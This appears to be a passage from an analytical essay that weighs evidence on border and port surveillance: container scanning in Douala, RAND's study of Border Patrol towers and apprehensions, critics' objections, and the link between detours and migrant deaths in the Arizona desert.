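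From 2020 through 2025, the port scanned 731,198 of 732,907 imported containers, or 99.8%, according to the tables in WCO News (2026). Most of the exceptions were tanks, open containers and outsized loads, which officers usually inspect by hand. Customs scanned slightly more export containers than the port shipped, because exporters withdrew some after the scan.

In the sector responsible for the port, almost 90% of the declarations that customs corrected in 2025 were corrected because of scanner images. In one case, an importer had declared only the vehicles in a container, but the image showed other goods. In another, an exporter had declared squared logs as sawn timber to get a tax exemption.

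The article is a descriptive account by the agency that uses the scanners, and it has no comparison group. The 90% is a share of the errors that customs found, so it does not show how many errors customs missed. Part of the figure may also reflect procedure. According to WCO News' *Container scanning* (2019), inspectors must look at the image before they release any goods, so they will often spot an error there first even if the paperwork would also have revealed it. The port has recently added software that detects anomalies and compares images with declarations, but Pekassa Nsangou does not separate its effect from that of the scanners.

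Pekassa Nsangou also credits scanning with helping to raise revenue. The sector collected 690.3 billion CFA francs in 2025, up 13% from 611.6 billion in 2021. But the port was already scanning 99.9% of imported containers in 2021, so an increase in scanning cannot explain the rise. The number of imported containers grew by 12% over the same period, which accounts for nearly all of it. Revenue might still have been lower without scanning, but these figures are not enough to estimate by how much.

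Cameroon Customs has had two good opportunities to measure the effect of its scanners. It could compare corrections per 1,000 declarations before and after the change in 2016, although in a 2019 article it called the scanners' efficiency very difficult to quantify. It could also examine the disruption of early 2026, when two companies claimed the right to run the scanners. CameroonOnline's *Douala Port Standoff* reports that one operated the machines while the customs software remained tied to the other. If customs found fewer errors in containers that arrived without usable images, the difference would be a fair estimate of how many more errors it finds with the images.

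Douala's experience is weak evidence about scanning private cars for drugs. Scanning everything is more productive with containers, because each one comes with a declaration to check the image against and because false declarations are probably far more common than hidden drugs.

### How RAND compared zones

Treyger and colleagues wanted to know how many people the Border Patrol would have apprehended in an area if it had not installed surveillance equipment there. They studied four kinds:

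- Integrated Fixed Towers, which are 80 to 160 feet tall and carry radar and cameras, mostly in the Tucson sector;
- tactical aerostats (tethered balloons), mostly in the Rio Grande Valley;
- RAID towers, movable towers from the same programme as the aerostats;
- newer remote video towers, which have cameras but no radar.

The Border Patrol divides the southwest border into about 700 zones. The researchers used the coordinates of each apprehension to count apprehensions by zone and month. They treated a zone as covered if at least 30% of its area was within range of the equipment. Their main analysis used 573 zones over the 76 months ending in March 2019.

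They first used a method called difference in differences, which compares the change in covered zones with the change elsewhere. Suppose apprehensions fall from 100 to 60 in a zone with a new tower, and from 200 to 160 in a zone without one. The first zone keeps 60% of its apprehensions and the second keeps 80%. Dividing 60% by 80% gives 75%, so the estimated effect of the tower is a 25% fall. The full model does this for all zones and months together:

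log(expected apprehensions) = *m* + *z* + *δD*

Here *m* captures anything that affects the whole border in a given month, such as a change in the American economy, and *z* captures lasting differences between zones, such as a mountain range. *D* is 1 if the zone has the equipment that month and 0 otherwise. The estimated effect in per cent is 100 × (e^*δ* − 1).

The method assumes that, without the equipment, apprehensions would have changed by the same proportion in both groups of zones. That is doubtful, because the Border Patrol puts equipment where it expects trouble, and migration changed differently over time in Arizona and Texas. The researchers therefore ran one version of the analysis that allowed yearly changes to differ between sectors, and another that compared zones only with others in the same sector.

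They also used synthetic controls. For each group of covered zones, this method builds a comparison from a weighted mix of uncovered zones, choosing the weights so that the mix closely matches the covered zones' apprehensions in the three years before the equipment arrived. If apprehensions in the two diverge after it arrives, the equipment is a plausible cause.

### Fewer apprehensions near the tall towers

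Every approach pointed to fewer apprehensions after Integrated Fixed Towers went up:

| Comparison | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| All zones, same trend everywhere | −49% |
| All zones, separate yearly trends by sector | −27% |
| Tucson zones only | −21% |
| Synthetic control, zones covered in August 2015 | −36% after about two years |
| Synthetic control, zones covered in December 2018 | −59% within six months |

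In the model with separate sector trends, the 95% confidence interval was a fall of 18% to 34%. The towers went up in five rounds, and the difference from the synthetic control was not statistically significant in the middle three.

By contrast, the other equipment was associated with more apprehensions, but the evidence was weaker. Apprehensions rose by 27% to 32% with aerostats in the two better difference-in-differences models. The synthetic control showed a rise of 77% a year after the first round of aerostats but no clear effect from the second, for which the match was poor. The same two models showed rises of 27% to 35% for RAID towers, but synthetic controls gave inconsistent results. The evidence on remote video towers was weaker still. Some of these effects were negative in the simplest model, so the results depended heavily on the assumption about trends.

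A rise in apprehensions probably means that the equipment helped agents detect more people, but better detection is unlikely to explain a fall. Treyger and colleagues therefore concluded that the tall towers had deterred people from crossing the zones they covered. Crossings may have fallen more than apprehensions did. For example, if the towers also raised the share of crossers caught from 50% to 60%, a 27% fall in apprehensions would mean that about 39% fewer people crossed.

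People described here as "deterred" may still have crossed the border somewhere else. A senior CBP official in Tucson told the researchers that migrants begin to "walk around the viewshed" of a new tower, meaning the area visible from it. The study did not measure crossings in neighbouring zones, so it cannot distinguish people who gave up from people who took another route.

Diversion can also exaggerate a tower's estimated effect. Suppose two neighbouring zones each have 100 apprehensions a month, and a tower in one shifts 20 of them to the other. The counts become 80 and 120. Comparing the two zones would suggest that the tower cut apprehensions by a third, but they fell by only a fifth in its own zone and not at all in total. This problem should be worse when the comparison zones are all nearby, but the Tucson-only model gave a smaller fall than the border-wide one. That is mildly reassuring,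 though the two models differ in other ways.

Apprehensions of Central Americans fell by more than half near the tall towers, while the fall for Mexicans was under 10% and could have been zero. This was unexpected, because many Central American migrants were seeking asylum and gave themselves up to agents, so a tower should have mattered less to them than to Mexican migrants trying to avoid arrest. Smugglers may have chosen the routes, or some Central Americans may have wanted to avoid detection after the government changed how it treated asylum seekers. The synthetic controls matched these subgroups less well, so this result is less certain than the overall fall.

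The researchers warned against relying on the exact percentages. The towers covered only 27 zones, and the difference-in-differences method tends to make results look more certain than they are. The Border Patrol may also have moved agents out of zones with towers, which would reduce apprehensions there without deterring anyone. The researchers thought managers were unlikely to routinely move agents out of busy areas, but they had no data on where agents worked. The journal version, *Quasi-Experimental Evaluations of Border-Enforcement Measures* (Robbins, Treyger and Chang, 2025), kept the same main conclusion and warnings.

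### The consultants' objections

Wayne Esser and Ilia Rosenberg, consultants who have held senior posts on government border and defence programmes, criticised the RAND study in HSToday. Their firm advises on surveillance systems, so they have a commercial interest in how the government judges such equipment, but their objections still deserve an answer.

They argued that the study explained at length why apprehensions are a poor measure, then relied on them alone. They wrote that when smugglers move elsewhere, a fall in apprehensions cannot measure how effective a particular technology is. This is a good reason not to rank equipment by the size or direction of the effect. But it does not contradict the study's main finding, because the researchers' definition of deterrence included smugglers moving elsewhere.

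Esser and Rosenberg also objected to comparing equipment that works in different terrain. Tall towers with long-range radar suit open desert, they wrote, while remote video towers often stand beside fences and lights in places where radar would not work well. In GAO's 2017 audit, Border Patrol officials likewise said that the tall towers' radar may not suit towns, where crossers can blend in with other people. The RAND results therefore don't show that a tall tower in south Texas would reduce apprehensions there. This objection applies less to the Arizona estimate, because one version compared Tucson zones only with each other.

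Their complaint that the study overlooked political and economic causes of migration is weaker. The models remove any influence that affects the whole border in the same month, and the better ones also allow for yearly changes in each sector. They cannot remove the effect of a local change that happened just as the towers arrived, such as a smuggling group abandoning a particular valley. The five separate rounds make such a coincidence less likely to explain the whole result, though only two rounds gave clear results on their own.

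Researchers could use the same method to study vehicle scanners, which CBP has installed at different ports at different times. They could compare seizures at ports that already had scanners with seizures at ports that did not yet have them, and check whether smuggling shifted between the two groups.

### Longer routes and deaths

People who walk around a tower may face a more dangerous route. Samuel Chambers, a geographer at the University of Arizona, has modeled how camera towers push migrants from direct routes into mountains and desert that are hard to monitor. Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier* (2022) reports his calculation that these detours often require more water than a person can carry. Chambers also used coroners' records to map where bodies were discovered, and found that more were now in remote areas outside the towers' range.

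Boyce, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *Manufacturing Desolation*, modelled how much water people lose through sweat in the desert in the west of southern Arizona, given the temperature and the effort of walking. They concluded that the government had made the area more remote over time and that this measurably increased the risk of death. Their explanation extends beyond surveillance to the removal of earlier residents, limits on public access and the prosecution of people who bring aid, while agents gained more access. They also argue that the limits on public access hide the number of deaths and have contributed to the disappearance of thousands of people.

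Water limits how far someone can detour because each litre weighs a kilogram. Suppose a walker loses 0.8 litres an hour and carries eight litres, enough for ten hours. A detour that turns a ten-hour walk into a 14-hour one requires 11.2 litres. At 0.6 litres an hour, the longer walk requires 8.4 litres, barely more than the walker carries. The estimated danger therefore depends on assumptions about heat, pace, rest and load, as well as on the route.

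Migrants' routes are the hardest part to check. A model can calculate the easiest path outside a tower's view, but migrants may not know exactly what the tower can see, and a guide may choose a path for other reasons. Records of where bodies were found are an imperfect check on the model, because some bodies lie undiscovered for years in places where nobody goes. A rise in deaths may also result from more people crossing, hotter weather or new fences.

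John Mennell, a Border Patrol spokesperson in Arizona, blamed smugglers, telling Context that they lead people into the mountains and abandon them there. He said surveillance helps agents find those in trouble. Agents answered more than a dozen calls for help a day. The aid group No More Deaths replied that migrants had turned to smugglers largely because enforcement had made the crossing harder.

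Both accounts can be partly true. The overall effect of a tower on deaths is roughly

change in deaths = *M*(*d*₂ − *d*₁) − *S*

where *M* is the number of people who switch routes, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the risks of dying on the old and new routes, and *S* is the number of people who survive because the tower helped agents reach them. If 10,000 people switch from a route where one in 5,000 dies to one where one in 500 dies, 18 more people die, unless the tower saves at least that many. Rescues also affect the map of bodies. If agents save people within a tower's range, a larger share of the remaining deaths will be outside it even if nobody has changed route.

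RAND's results support the claim that some people avoid the towers, but they don't cover deaths. The UN's migration agency counted 727 deaths on the US–Mexico border in 2021, and searchers found 225 bodies near the Arizona border that year, the most since aid groups began counting in the 1990s. No study described here has established how many deaths surveillance caused or prevented. Researchers could apply RAND's method to the coroners' records, comparing deaths in and around covered zones before and after each tower arrived, but they would need to allow for undiscovered bodies.

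### Older towers and newer software

Most of this evidence comes from before towers with artificial intelligence were common. RAND's data end in March 2019, and the tall towers it studied combined radar and cameras that agents monitored. Chambers's work in the 2022 article concerns camera towers in general. The 2025 paper by Boyce and colleagues is recent, but it examines the desert and access to it, not tower software.

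Automated detection could alter the balance between catching people and diverting them. Migrants respond to a tower they can see or have heard about, so new software on an old tower may have little effect on their route at first. But if the software alerts agents to people they used to miss, apprehensions should rise. Smugglers may then learn that the route is riskier and move, and apprehensions would fall again. Researchers could observe this during DHS's planned upgrade of 148 existing towers, because the software will change while the towers stay where they are. The Border Patrol would need to record the date of each upgrade and count apprehensions, rescues and deaths both near the towers and in neighbouring zones.
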